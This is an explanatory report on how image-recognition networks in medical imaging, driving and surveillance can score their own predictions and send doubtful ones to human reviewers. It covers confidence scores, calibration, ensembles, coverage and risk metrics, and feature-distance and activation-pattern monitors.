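# When image-recognition networks should ask for human help: monitoring and escalating CNN predictions in driving, medical imaging and surveillance

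## What does it mean for an image-recognition network to ask for human help?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that recognises what an image shows by applying layers of learned local filters. Hospitals use CNNs to look for disease on X-rays, carmakers to find pedestrians in camera images, and police forces and building operators to match faces or spot weapons in video. All of these networks make mistakes. One way to limit the harm is to act on the predictions that look safe and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

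"Asking for help" is a figure of speech. A component called the monitor scores how doubtful each prediction is, and a fixed rule sends the prediction to a human reviewer when the score crosses a threshold. Sending a prediction to a person instead of acting on it automatically is called escalation. The idea is older than modern networks. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) traces prediction with a "reject option" back about sixty years.

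### From pixels to a class

The network receives an image as a grid of pixel brightness values. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds the results. A high sum means that part of the image resembles the filter's pattern. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis on automated driving, gives a simple example in which a 4 × 4 filter on a 9 × 7 image produces a 6 × 4 map of sums. Pooling layers then shrink the maps by keeping one number for each small block, which makes the result less sensitive to a shape's exact position.

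An algorithm sets the filters' weights during training. It compares the network's output on each labelled image with the correct label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Early layers typically come to respond to edges and corners, and later layers build on these.

By the end the image has become a list of numbers, its features. A final layer computes a weighted sum of the features for every class on the network's list. These sums are the logits, raw scores without a fixed scale. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to one:

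$$P_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$. Suppose a chest X-ray network has three classes and gives an image the logits 2 for "normal", 1 for "pneumonia" and 0 for "collapsed lung". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the softmax probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts "normal", and its confidence, meaning the highest probability, is 0.67.

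Softmax cannot produce the answer "none of these", because the probabilities must add up to one across the listed classes. It also depends only on the differences between the scores, so logits of −8, −9 and −10 would give the same 0.67, although every class has a far lower score. This network would therefore label a photograph of a shoe as one of three chest findings, possibly with high confidence. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. The network labelled about 4,000 of them as digits, each with a probability between 0.95 and 1.

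Many current vision systems use a transformer instead of a CNN. A transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence the others. Most monitoring methods also work on transformers that classify images, because these networks usually end the same way as CNNs, with features, logits and softmax. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested one monitor on both types of network, with good results on both. It also warns that some methods that alter the network's inner activity before it computes the logits often perform much worse on transformers, because their designers tuned them mostly on CNNs.

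### One image through the loop

When the network labels the X-ray "normal" with a confidence of 0.67, the monitor has to score that prediction from indirect evidence, because nothing available to it shows whether the patient has pneumonia. The simplest monitor uses the confidence itself as its score, while others examine the image or the activity inside the network.

Suppose the hospital has set the threshold at 0.90. The score is lower, so the system withholds the prediction and places the image in a radiologist's queue. If the score had been 0.95, the system would have filed the X-ray as normal and no one would have looked at it. The radiologist compares the image with an older one, reads the patient's notes and diagnoses early pneumonia. A doctor starts treatment. The system stores the image, the prediction, the score and the radiologist's diagnosis together.

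The last step, recording the case, is easy to skip, but it lets engineers check how often escalated predictions were wrong and add the image to the training set under its correct label. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes storing images for later labelling and retraining as common practice in industry. This makes the system safer in the long run but doesn't help with the case at hand.

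Geifman and El-Yaniv define a selective classifier as a pair of functions, where $f$ predicts a class and $g$ determines whether the system uses that prediction. For an image $x$, the system uses the class $f(x)$ if $g(x) = 1$ and outputs "don't know" if $g(x) = 0$. With a threshold $\tau$, $g(x)$ equals 1 whenever the confidence score is at least $\tau$. The definition does not cover what happens after "don't know", and Ferreira and colleagues observe that studies of monitoring usually stop once the monitor has raised a flag.

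*An Uncertainty-based Human-in-the-loop System for Industrial Tool Wear Analysis*, by Treiss, Walk and Kühl, is an exception, though it comes from outside the three fields this report covers. Its CNN marks worn areas on photographs of metal-cutting tools, and a separate statistical model uses the network's uncertainty to estimate how good each marking is. Markings with a good estimate go straight to automated analysis, and a human expert annotates the other images by hand. In a simulation, choosing the expert's images this way improved the results more than choosing them at random. Random selection is the right comparison because any system improves when an expert redoes part of its work.

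### Coverage, selective risk and silent errors

Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, meaning that it acts on them without asking a person. Selective risk is the error rate among those accepted predictions. Suppose a network classifies 10,000 images and gets 500 of them wrong. The system escalates 1,500 images, including 400 of the errors. Coverage is then 85%, and selective risk is about 1.2%, because 100 of the 8,500 accepted predictions are wrong.

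| | Network right | Network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 8,400 | 100 | 8,500 |
| Escalated | 1,100 | 400 | 1,500 |
| All images | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

Coverage is 8,500 out of 10,000, or 85%. Selective risk is 100 out of 8,500, or about 1.2%, compared with an error rate of 5% for the network alone. The improvement comes entirely from the monitor's ability to identify wrong predictions. If the system had escalated 1,500 images at random, they would have contained about 75 errors. The 8,500 accepted images would have contained the other 425, an error rate of 5%.

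The invented figures are close to real ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a CNN on a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and it misclassified about 6.5% of its test images. With confidence as the score and a coverage of about 85%, the error rate among accepted predictions fell to 1.5%. However, the test images came from the same collection as the training images, which made this an easier test than a hospital or a road would be.

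The 100 wrong predictions in the "accepted" row are silent errors. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) stress in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* that a silent error requires two failures. The network predicts the wrong class, and its confidence score fails to expose the mistake. Silent errors can therefore be reduced by improving the network's predictions or its confidence score. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue for evaluating the two together, because a change that improves the score can make the predictions worse. Good calibration, which means that stated confidence matches how often the network is right, does not remove silent errors. If a network is right on 95% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.95, a system that accepts all of those predictions still accepts the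 5% that are wrong.

Coverage and selective risk do not fully describe how well the system works. In the example, the network had correctly classified 1,100 of the images sent to reviewers, nearly three in every four. Selective risk also excludes the reviewers' mistakes. If they misjudge one escalated image in ten, they add 150 errors to the 100 silent ones, and the whole system is wrong on 2.5% of images while selective risk remains 1.2%. The calculation also gives a missed tumour and a needless alarm the same weight. A stricter threshold would lower coverage, and usually selective risk, but give the reviewers more work.

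### What the person is there to do

"A human in the loop" can refer to quite different jobs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose sorting them by what happens if the person does nothing. In one kind, no decision takes effect until the person approves it. In the other, the system runs by default while the person supervises continuously and can stop it or change what it does. The difference on screen may be only a few words, such as "proceed if approved" instead of "proceed unless vetoed within ten seconds", but if the operator has left the room, only the second system goes ahead.

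Escalation creates a third job, which is to judge only the cases that the monitor sends. Under Baum and Laux's definitions, this reviewer is a gate for the escalated images and has no role for the accepted ones. It is normal for one system to mix human roles in this way. In their example, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its route by itself unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene.

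The person's job determines which errors they can catch. In the invented example, an approver looks at all 10,000 images and could in principle find all 500 errors. A reviewer of escalated cases looks at 1,500 images and can't find the 100 silent errors, however skilled they are, because the network never escalates those images. A supervisor can see the whole stream but has to notice each error unprompted when nearly all the predictions are correct.

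Which job makes sense depends on the field. A radiologist can usually spend minutes on an X-ray, and many reports can wait for hours. A missed cancer may be fatal, while a false alarm leads to another scan and some anxious days. In a moving car there may be almost no time. Kuhn cites a simulator study in which drivers who had not been watching the road needed up to 40 seconds to regain full control, and at 108 km/h a car travels 1.2 kilometres in that time. If the network misses a pedestrian, that person can be dead within seconds. False alarms are dangerous too, because emergency braking may not be safe on a motorway, as Ferreira and colleagues note. In surveillance, a camera operator may have a few seconds to check an apparent gun and rather longer to check a face match. Missing a gun can let an armed person into a school, and a false alarm can send armed police to confront someone holding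 an umbrella.

### Why the network gets images wrong

Kuhn identifies three sources of failure in a network in working order, and human help is more useful against some of them than others.

An image may be ambiguous because it lacks the information the network needs, as when raindrops cover the camera lens. Engineers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and no amount of training can recover what the drops hide. A person looking at the same image may do no better, so escalation helps in these cases only if the reviewer has extra information, such as a second X-ray view, the patient's history or a clear view through the windscreen.

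Epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, comes from a gap in training. Kuhn describes a bicycle strapped to the roof of a car. The picture is sharp, but the network was trained on many cars and many bicycles that always appeared separately. More training images would fix this. Escalation probably works best here, because most people would recognise the scene at once and their answer is the label that the next round of training needs.

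Distribution shift means that the images a network sees in use differ from those it was trained on. Animals on a motorway are a shift for a network whose training set had none. In medicine, Bungert and colleagues list corrupted images, unseen variants of a disease, and new clinics with different scanners and protocols. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector trained on summer images and then used on people in winter coats. Sometimes the new object belongs to none of the network's classes. If a network has no class for dogs, every answer it can give for a dog crossing the road is wrong. Shift also tends to affect many images at once. A new scanner changes every image from the day it is installed, so reviewers receive many more images to check or, if the monitor misses the change, more errors go unnoticed.

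These sources overlap. Training on rainy images reduces errors in the rain, so part of the raindrop problem was a gap in training. And an unusual image doesn't always lead to a wrong prediction. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a network that tells apes from bears. A breed of ape missing from the training set is a shift, but the network may well label it "ape" anyway, and escalating it would then waste a reviewer's time. The network can also mislabel an ordinary photograph of a bear. Jaeger and colleagues, like Ferreira and colleagues, conclude that engineers should judge a monitor by how well it detects the network's mistakes, rather than by how well it detects unfamiliar images.

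## How well does a network's own confidence reveal its errors?

Scoring a prediction takes the least computation when the score uses numbers the network has already computed. The simplest such score is the confidence, which researchers also call the maximum softmax probability. The chest X-ray in the earlier example, with softmax probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, had a confidence of 0.67. A second X-ray with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would have a confidence of 0.98.

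Confidence ignores how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. Predictive entropy takes every class into account:

$$H = -\sum_c P_c \ln P_c$$

For the first X-ray, the three terms are 0.27, 0.34 and 0.22, which add up to 0.83. For the second, they are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.05, or about 0.11. The maximum entropy for three classes is 1.10, when all three are equally probable. High entropy indicates doubt, so a system that uses it escalates images whose entropy is above the threshold.

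Two predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. Probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0 have an entropy of 0.67, while 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 have an entropy of 0.95. With only two classes, confidence and entropy always rank images in the same order, and even with ten classes *ShiftGuard* (2026) found almost no difference between the two rankings.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

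Many networks are poorly calibrated, with confidence higher than their accuracy. The network in *ShiftGuard* had an average confidence of 98.1% on a set of images but classified 92.4% of them correctly.

The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Suppose 60% of predictions fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.95, and the other 40% fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.058.

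Temperature scaling is a common repair. It divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax step. Engineers choose $T$ using labelled images that they kept out of training. With two classes, the confidence depends only on $d$, the difference between the two logits:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

A difference $d$ of 4 gives a confidence of 0.98, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.88. For another image with a difference of 2, the same temperature lowers the confidence from 0.88 to 0.73. The first image has the higher confidence at any temperature, because confidence always rises with $d$. A system that escalates the least confident 15% of images therefore escalates the same ones before and after scaling. If it instead uses a fixed threshold of 0.90, scaling causes it to escalate the first image too, but lowering the threshold would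 reverse this.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change which of two images has the higher confidence. An image with logits 4, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.96, and one with logits 3, 0 and −10 has 0.95. At a temperature of 2 these become 0.79 and 0.82, because scaling raises the combined probability of the other two classes more for the first image. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) concludes that such swaps can help slightly but that the effect is inherently limited. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), reports results for a small CNN on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.142 to 0.008, but the distance from an ideal monitor, which accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one, only fell from 0.086 to 0.085.

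A network can be well calibrated without ranking its correct predictions above its errors, and vice versa. If it gives every image a confidence of 0.95 and is right on 95% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to pick out the 5% to escalate. If it gives 0.60 to every correct prediction and 0.55 to every wrong one, it is poorly calibrated, but a threshold between the two numbers catches every error. Some calibration methods damage the ranking. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with a single value for its bin, and Rabanser and Papernot warn that the choice between images in the same bin then becomes effectively random.

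### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

A single output doesn't show whether a slightly different network would have chosen another class. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles both produce several outputs for the same image.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, so that the network does not depend on a few of them. Engineers normally disable it after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on. The network processes the same image repeatedly, with different units off each time, and the monitor averages the softmax probabilities. This requires only one trained network, but each pass adds computing time. Jaeger and colleagues used 50 passes per image, and *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which presents a software library for such methods, used 10.

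*Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) applied the method to brain scans with four possible classes. A CNN classified 96.4% of the test scans correctly. After the monitor withheld the most uncertain 5%, accuracy on the rest was 98.0%. The monitor therefore caught a little under half of the errors, although it withheld enough scans to have caught them all.

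A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, trained separately from different random starting weights. Each network processes the image once, and the monitor averages their probabilities. Five networks need roughly five times the training, storage and computation of one. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, measured about 45 milliseconds per image for five networks running in turn on one graphics processor. That delay would hardly matter in an ultrasound clinic, but a car with several cameras has much less time to spare.

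The monitor can take the confidence or entropy of the averaged probabilities, or it can measure how much the outputs disagree. A common measure of disagreement is mutual information, the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

$$MI = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Here $p_m$ is the output of network $m$, $M$ is the number of networks and $\bar{p}$ is their average output. Suppose two networks both give a thyroid nodule a 0.5 probability of being malignant. The average is 0.5, so both terms equal 0.69 and the mutual information is zero. If one network gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but each network's output has an entropy of only 0.06, so the mutual information is about 0.64.

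In theory, disagreement between predictions points to epistemic uncertainty, which more training images could remove, while uncertainty shared by all the predictions points to an ambiguous image. The evidence for this division is mixed. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a comparison of four methods in which ensembles separated the two kinds of uncertainty best. Jaeger and colleagues expected mutual information from Monte Carlo dropout to do better on unfamiliar images and average entropy to do better on familiar ones, but only the second expectation held.

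### Measuring how well a score ranks errors

To compare scores, researchers need a measure that does not depend on one threshold. The simplest is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) for errors, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a random score and 1 for a perfect one. The AUROC does not measure how many errors the network makes, so a change that adds many easily detected errors can raise it.

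The risk–coverage curve reflects the network's accuracy. Researchers sort the predictions from most to least confident, accept them one at a time, and plot the selective risk at each level of coverage. The area under this curve, the AURC, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes the AURC as the expected selective risk at a randomly chosen coverage.

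Because the AURC averages error rates, it favours an accurate network even if that network's confidence is useless. Compare two invented networks, one with 2% errors and a random score, the other with 30% errors and a score that ranks every error last:

| | Errors | AUROC for errors | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate network, random score | 2% | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Weak network, perfect score | 30% | 1.0 | 0.050 | 0.045 |

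The accurate network has the better AURC, although its monitor does not help to identify errors. That ranking may be right for a system that accepts nearly every prediction. But a hospital that can review 30% of its images should prefer the weak network, which would then make no silent errors. To correct for accuracy, some researchers subtract the best AURC that a network of the same accuracy could reach, but Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, point to studies in which the result still depended on accuracy.

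Traub and colleagues mainly object that the AURC gives too much weight to the most confident errors. Take ten predictions, one of them wrong. If the wrong one has the highest confidence, the selective risk is 100% after one prediction is accepted, 50% after two and 33% after three, and the AURC is 0.29. If the wrong prediction comes fifth, the AURC is only 0.085. A single mislabelled test image near the top can therefore decide a comparison. They found such a case on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The method with the lower accuracy and the worse ranking had the better AURC, largely because the other method made a few very confident errors. The most confident errors of both methods were on images that were ambiguous or had the wrong label.

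They propose a different area, the AUGRC, based on "generalized risk". This is the share of all predictions that the system accepts and gets wrong. In the earlier example with 100 silent errors among 10,000 images, it is 1%, slightly below the selective risk of 1.2%. In the example with ten predictions, the AUGRC is 0.10 when the error comes first and 0.06 when it comes fifth, a much smaller difference. For a network with accuracy $a$:

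$$AUGRC = (1 - AUROC)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The first term shrinks as the ranking improves and reaches zero when the ranking is perfect. Only a more accurate network can reduce the second term. The AUGRC therefore also depends on accuracy, as the table shows, but improving either accuracy or ranking always improves it.

The score that does best on these measures may not be the best at a particular threshold. *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that divide a street scene into labelled regions, comparing scores for finding regions that were entirely wrong. In one test, the score with the higher AUROC (0.842 against 0.838) left slightly more failures among the accepted regions at 90% coverage (24.7% against 24.5%). These differences are tiny, and the AUROC pooled all regions while the failure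 rate gave each image equal weight. Still, a team that knows what coverage it will use should compare scores at that coverage.

### The FD-Shifts benchmark

By 2022, researchers had published many replacements for plain confidence, usually testing each against a few rivals on a narrow range of images. Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark called FD-Shifts to compare them on equal terms, using AURC as the measure. It covered thirteen scores, both CNNs and transformers, and six image collections, including wildlife photographs, microscope images of tissue and house numbers. The test images included familiar ones, corrupted ones, unseen varieties of known classes, and objects from new classes.

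No method from the literature beat plain confidence across the realistic range of failures. On familiar wildlife photographs, plain confidence from a CNN had an AURC (area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better) of 0.062. ConfidNet, which trains an additional component to estimate the probability of the true class, scored 0.143. ConfidNet did better on the tissue images, with 0.005 against 0.010, but an engineer could not have known in advance where it would help.

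Monte Carlo dropout also gave uneven results. Averaging the softmax probabilities improved the wildlife figure to 0.053. But it made the CNN slightly worse on tissue from a different hospital, from 0.143 to 0.151, and the transformer much worse, from 0.063 to 0.304. The clearest exception to the success of plain confidence was images from new classes, especially ones unrelated to the network's task, where scores that use the raw logits or distances between features often did better.

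The benchmark also exposed a rounding problem in how programs compute confidence. Computers usually store these numbers with about seven significant digits, so a value such as 0.99999999 becomes exactly 1, and the monitor can't rank two such predictions by risk. For a transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of predictions and lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.95 to 0.86. Storing the logits with more digits before the softmax step fixes the problem with almost no overhead.

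FD-Shifts is now several years old, used CNNs that were small even then, and relied on the AURC. When Traub, Jaeger and colleagues repeated the comparison with the AUGRC, the top three scores changed on five of the six collections. They were testing the measure and did not set out to identify a new best score.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent results favour ensembles, though often by small margins. In Rabanser's table, using an ensemble of five small CNNs instead of one reduced the distance from the ideal monitor from 0.086 to 0.065. A single ResNet-18, which is a stronger network, reached 0.033 with plain confidence, and an ensemble of ResNet-18s reached 0.026. Some of the stronger network's gain may come from its accuracy, because this measure does not fully remove the effect of accuracy. In a test on driving scenes, *Torch-Uncertainty* found that ensembles of four networks scored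 best on most selective-classification measures, and that a lighter kind of ensemble gave good results with a quarter of the parameters.

In the thyroid study, the confidence of an ensemble's averaged output revealed errors better than the disagreement between its networks. Sadib and colleagues computed three scores from the same five networks. The predictions were identical, so any difference in AURC came from how the scores ranked them. The confidence of the averaged output had an AURC of 0.031, the variance between networks 0.036 and mutual information 0.045. Single networks with plain confidence averaged 0.032, nearly as good as the full ensemble and better than either measure of disagreement. The example of two networks that both output 0.5 suggests why disagreement does worse. Their mutual information is zero, so a monitor based on it would accept a prediction that is no better than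 chance.

More elaborate single networks can also come close to ensembles at detecting errors. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) tested one that combines several internal estimates in a single pass. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the network scored 99.18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.32 for an ensemble of five separate networks.

Kang and colleagues found that a learned score left fewer failed regions than entropy in all twelve of their comparisons, but it showed no clear advantage over ranking regions by an existing estimate of their probability of failure. Entropy was a weak baseline because they computed it from that same estimate, so a region that is 99% likely to be wrong has low entropy and an entropy monitor accepts it.

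### Why confidence is hard to beat, and when it fails

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews the earlier evaluations and reports that elaborate scores rarely outperform simple ones. One likely reason is that many errors on familiar images involve two classes that look alike. Their logits are then close together, so confidence is low on the images the network is most likely to get wrong. Many of the alternatives, such as entropy or the margin between the top two logits, are computed from the same logits and add little information.

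Rabanser and Papernot explain that when a network's softmax probabilities come closer to the true ones, its predictions improve and its confidence tends to rank errors better too. Higher accuracy can also make up for a weaker confidence score. In FD-Shifts, ConfidNet ranked errors better than Monte Carlo dropout on the CIFAR collections, but dropout had the lower AURC because it made the network more accurate.

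These advantages weaken when the images change. Rabanser and Papernot tested networks on increasingly corrupted photographs and on tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital system. As the images changed more, withholding the least confident predictions removed fewer of the errors, and the results fell further below those of an ideal monitor. This may be partly because computing confidence reduces a long list of features to a few class scores, a loss of information that Shin and Kim call a "structural bottleneck".

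The thyroid ensemble had the same problem when Sadib and colleagues applied it, without adjustment, to images from another collection. Accuracy fell from about 89% to 67%, and the ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.190. The networks did disagree more on the new images, so a threshold meant to pass half of them passed only a fifth. The system then recommended a needle biopsy for 94 of the images that passed, and 22 of those showed benign nodules. The thresholds were meant to keep errors to at most one in twenty recommendations, but nearly one in four was wrong.

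## What can a monitor detect that the confidence score misses?

A confident error is a wrong prediction to which the network gives a high probability. A confidence threshold can catch such errors only by also escalating many correct predictions, so the monitor needs information that confidence leaves out. One transformer that Shin and Kim tested represents each image with 768 features and computes its confidence, a single number, from them. Around any image, the confidence changes fastest when the features change in one particular direction. Small changes in the 767 directions perpendicular to it hardly affect the confidence.

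In a hypothetical network with two features and two classes, the difference between the logits equals the first feature, and the second feature has no effect on them. In every training image, the second feature was between −1 and 1. A new image with features 4 and 9 gets a confidence of 0.98, the same as an image with features 4 and 0, even though its second feature is far outside the training range. Only experiments can show whether such unusual features make an error more likely. Researchers have looked for useful signals in the features, the on–off activity of single units, the image itself and the output of a second network.

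### Distance from the training images

A feature-distance monitor compares the features of a new image with stored features from training. Shin and Kim's version, CANARY, works on a trained network and needs no further training. It applies principal component analysis to the features of correctly classified training images to find the directions, normally 512, in which those features vary most. It then removes those directions from every image's features. For the transformer with 768 features, this leaves a residual of 256 dimensions.

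Removing the directions with the most variation makes sense because they mostly separate one class from another, and the confidence score already reflects that separation. The residual contains the remaining variation.

If the network labels a photograph "bicycle", the monitor next compares the photograph's residual with those of the correctly classified bicycles in the training set and records the distance to the 100th nearest. A large distance means the image is unusual for a bicycle. On a set of difficult natural photographs, adding this class-specific distance to confidence helped every network. Adding the distance from the whole training set helped less and made the transformer's results worse.

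Distance and confidence have different scales, so CANARY converts both into percentiles, using correctly classified images kept out of training. Let $s_m$ be the share of those images with a confidence no higher than the new image's, and $s_r$ the share with a larger distance. The combined score is

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w) \ln s_r$$

where a lower $S$ means more doubt. Suppose image A has $s_m = 0.60$ and $s_r = 0.02$, so it is fairly confident but very unusual for its class, and image B has 0.40 and 0.50. With a weight $w$ of 0.80, A scores −1.19 and B scores −0.87, so the system escalates A first, although confidence alone would have escalated B first. With a weight of 0.95, the scores are −0.68 and −0.91, and B goes first again. Shin and Kim chose the weight for each network using ordinary images only, and it ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 on the main five networks.

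They tested those networks, three of them CNNs, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each network classified 77 sets of altered or unusual images: 75 with artificial damage such as noise or blur, one of the difficult natural photographs, and one of drawings and other renditions of familiar objects. In 382 of the 385 combinations of network and image set, CANARY ranked errors at least as well as confidence did, as measured by an AURC corrected for accuracy. In the other three, it was negligibly worse.

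The gains themselves were small. The table gives the average AUROC for errors over the 77 sets.

| Network | Type | Confidence | CANARY | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 |
| ConvNeXt-B | CNN | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.0079 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | CNN | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

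With the largest of these gains, the monitor puts only 88 more pairs in the right order out of every 10,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. For the same network, the AUGRC fell only from 0.155 to 0.153. The evidence is also narrower than the figure of 382 out of 385 suggests, because 375 of the combinations used damaged copies of the same photographs.

CANARY helped more where confidence was weak, raising EfficientNet-B4's AUROC on the renditions from 0.813 to 0.841. Shin and Kim found that the gain tends to be larger when confidence is worse at ranking errors on ordinary images, so engineers can estimate the benefit before installing the monitor. They checked this with two versions of one transformer that differed only in the last stage of training. The version with the weaker confidence score gained 0.0042 on average, compared with 0.0008 for the other.

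On CIFAR-100, the residuals of two CNNs were nearly useless by themselves, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.57, and the combined score improved by 0.0045 on one network and 0.0011 on the other. A rival method based on distance to class boundaries did better on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet it scored up to 0.066 below confidence alone. CANARY's main advantages are that it rarely makes results worse and adds only about 50 microseconds per image. Shin and Kim have not yet tested it on medical images.

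The monitor can also miss an error when an object's features resemble those of the wrong class. If a folded umbrella produces features typical of the rifles in the training set, the distance between them is small and the network's confidence may be high, so the monitor can't detect the mistake.

### On–off patterns inside the network

Many CNNs contain units that output zero when their weighted sum is negative and pass the sum on when it is positive. Each unit is therefore either off or on for a given image, and a layer's states can be recorded as a pattern of zeros and ones. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor from these patterns. After training the network, they ran the training images through it again. For each image it classified correctly, they stored the pattern from a layer near the output under that image's class.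 In use, the monitor checks whether a new image's pattern is close to one stored for the predicted class.

The monitor measures closeness by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two patterns differ. Suppose it watches four units and has stored the patterns 1010 and 1011 for the class "car". A new image that the network labels "car" produces the pattern 0110. This differs from 1010 in two positions and from 1011 in three, so its distance to the nearest stored pattern is 2. The monitor flags the image if the maximum allowed distance is 1, but accepts it if the maximum is 2.

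Four units have only 16 possible patterns. With no allowance, the monitor accepts the two stored patterns and flags the other 14. It accepts eight patterns with an allowance of 1 and 14 with an allowance of 2, which leaves only 0100 and 0101 to trigger a warning. A monitor with a small allowance therefore flags many new but harmless images, while one with a large allowance accepts almost any image.

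The same thing happened when Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on handwritten digits. The network misclassified 1.19% of the images, or 119 in 10,000. The table converts the study's percentages into counts.

| Allowed distance | Flagged images per 10,000 | Errors among them | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

Widening the allowance raised the share of flagged images that were real errors from 11% to 32%, but the monitor then missed five out of every six errors. A similar monitor for stop signs flagged 33% of images with no allowance and 4.6% with an allowance of 3. At the wider setting, just over half of the flagged images were real errors. These results are far better than random flagging, but Cheng and colleagues did not compare them with a confidence threshold, so the results do not show how many of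 the errors the confidence score would have missed.

Storing patterns also takes a lot of memory. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, ran out of memory on a computer with 8 gigabytes when they built a pattern monitor for a layer of 84 units. For each class, their alternative stores the lowest and highest value that each unit reached in training. These ranges define a box, or several boxes if the class forms separate clusters. If one unit ranged from 0 to 0.04 and another from 0.27 to 0.39, the monitor flags an image the network assigns to that class if their values are 0.02 and 0.50. Checking an image took less than a millisecond.

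Outside standard image collections, false alarms became the main difficulty. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, used such monitors on a laboratory race track, where slight changes in daylight triggered warnings. The best ordinary monitor raised a false alarm on 0.62% of images. Cheng calculated how far each unit's value could move if the training data changed slightly, and widened the accepted range to match. False alarms fell to 0.125%, while the monitor detected darkness, ice and a construction site about as often as before. Some other monitors raised no false alarms but gave few warnings of any kind.

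Even a false-alarm rate of 0.125% is a lot for a person to handle. A camera taking 30 images a second would produce a false alarm about every 27 seconds on average if each flagged image counted separately. A system that alerts a driver would therefore have to combine evidence from several images first.

### Rebuilding the image

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. Engineers train it only on ordinary images, so it usually rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The difference between the original and the rebuilt image can therefore serve as a score of how unfamiliar the image is. This monitor needs only the camera image, not access to the network that makes the predictions.

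Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, used a variational autoencoder, which gives a lower bound on how probable an image is given the training images. They trained it on simulated views of a motorway in sunshine and tested it on foggy versions of motorway scenes and on 488 city scenes. Every foggy or city image scored as less probable than every sunny motorway image, which gives a perfect AUROC of 1.

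That AUROC measures how well the monitor separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Henriksson and colleagues tested the monitor without an image-recognition network, so they could not measure how many recognition errors the monitor would have caught.

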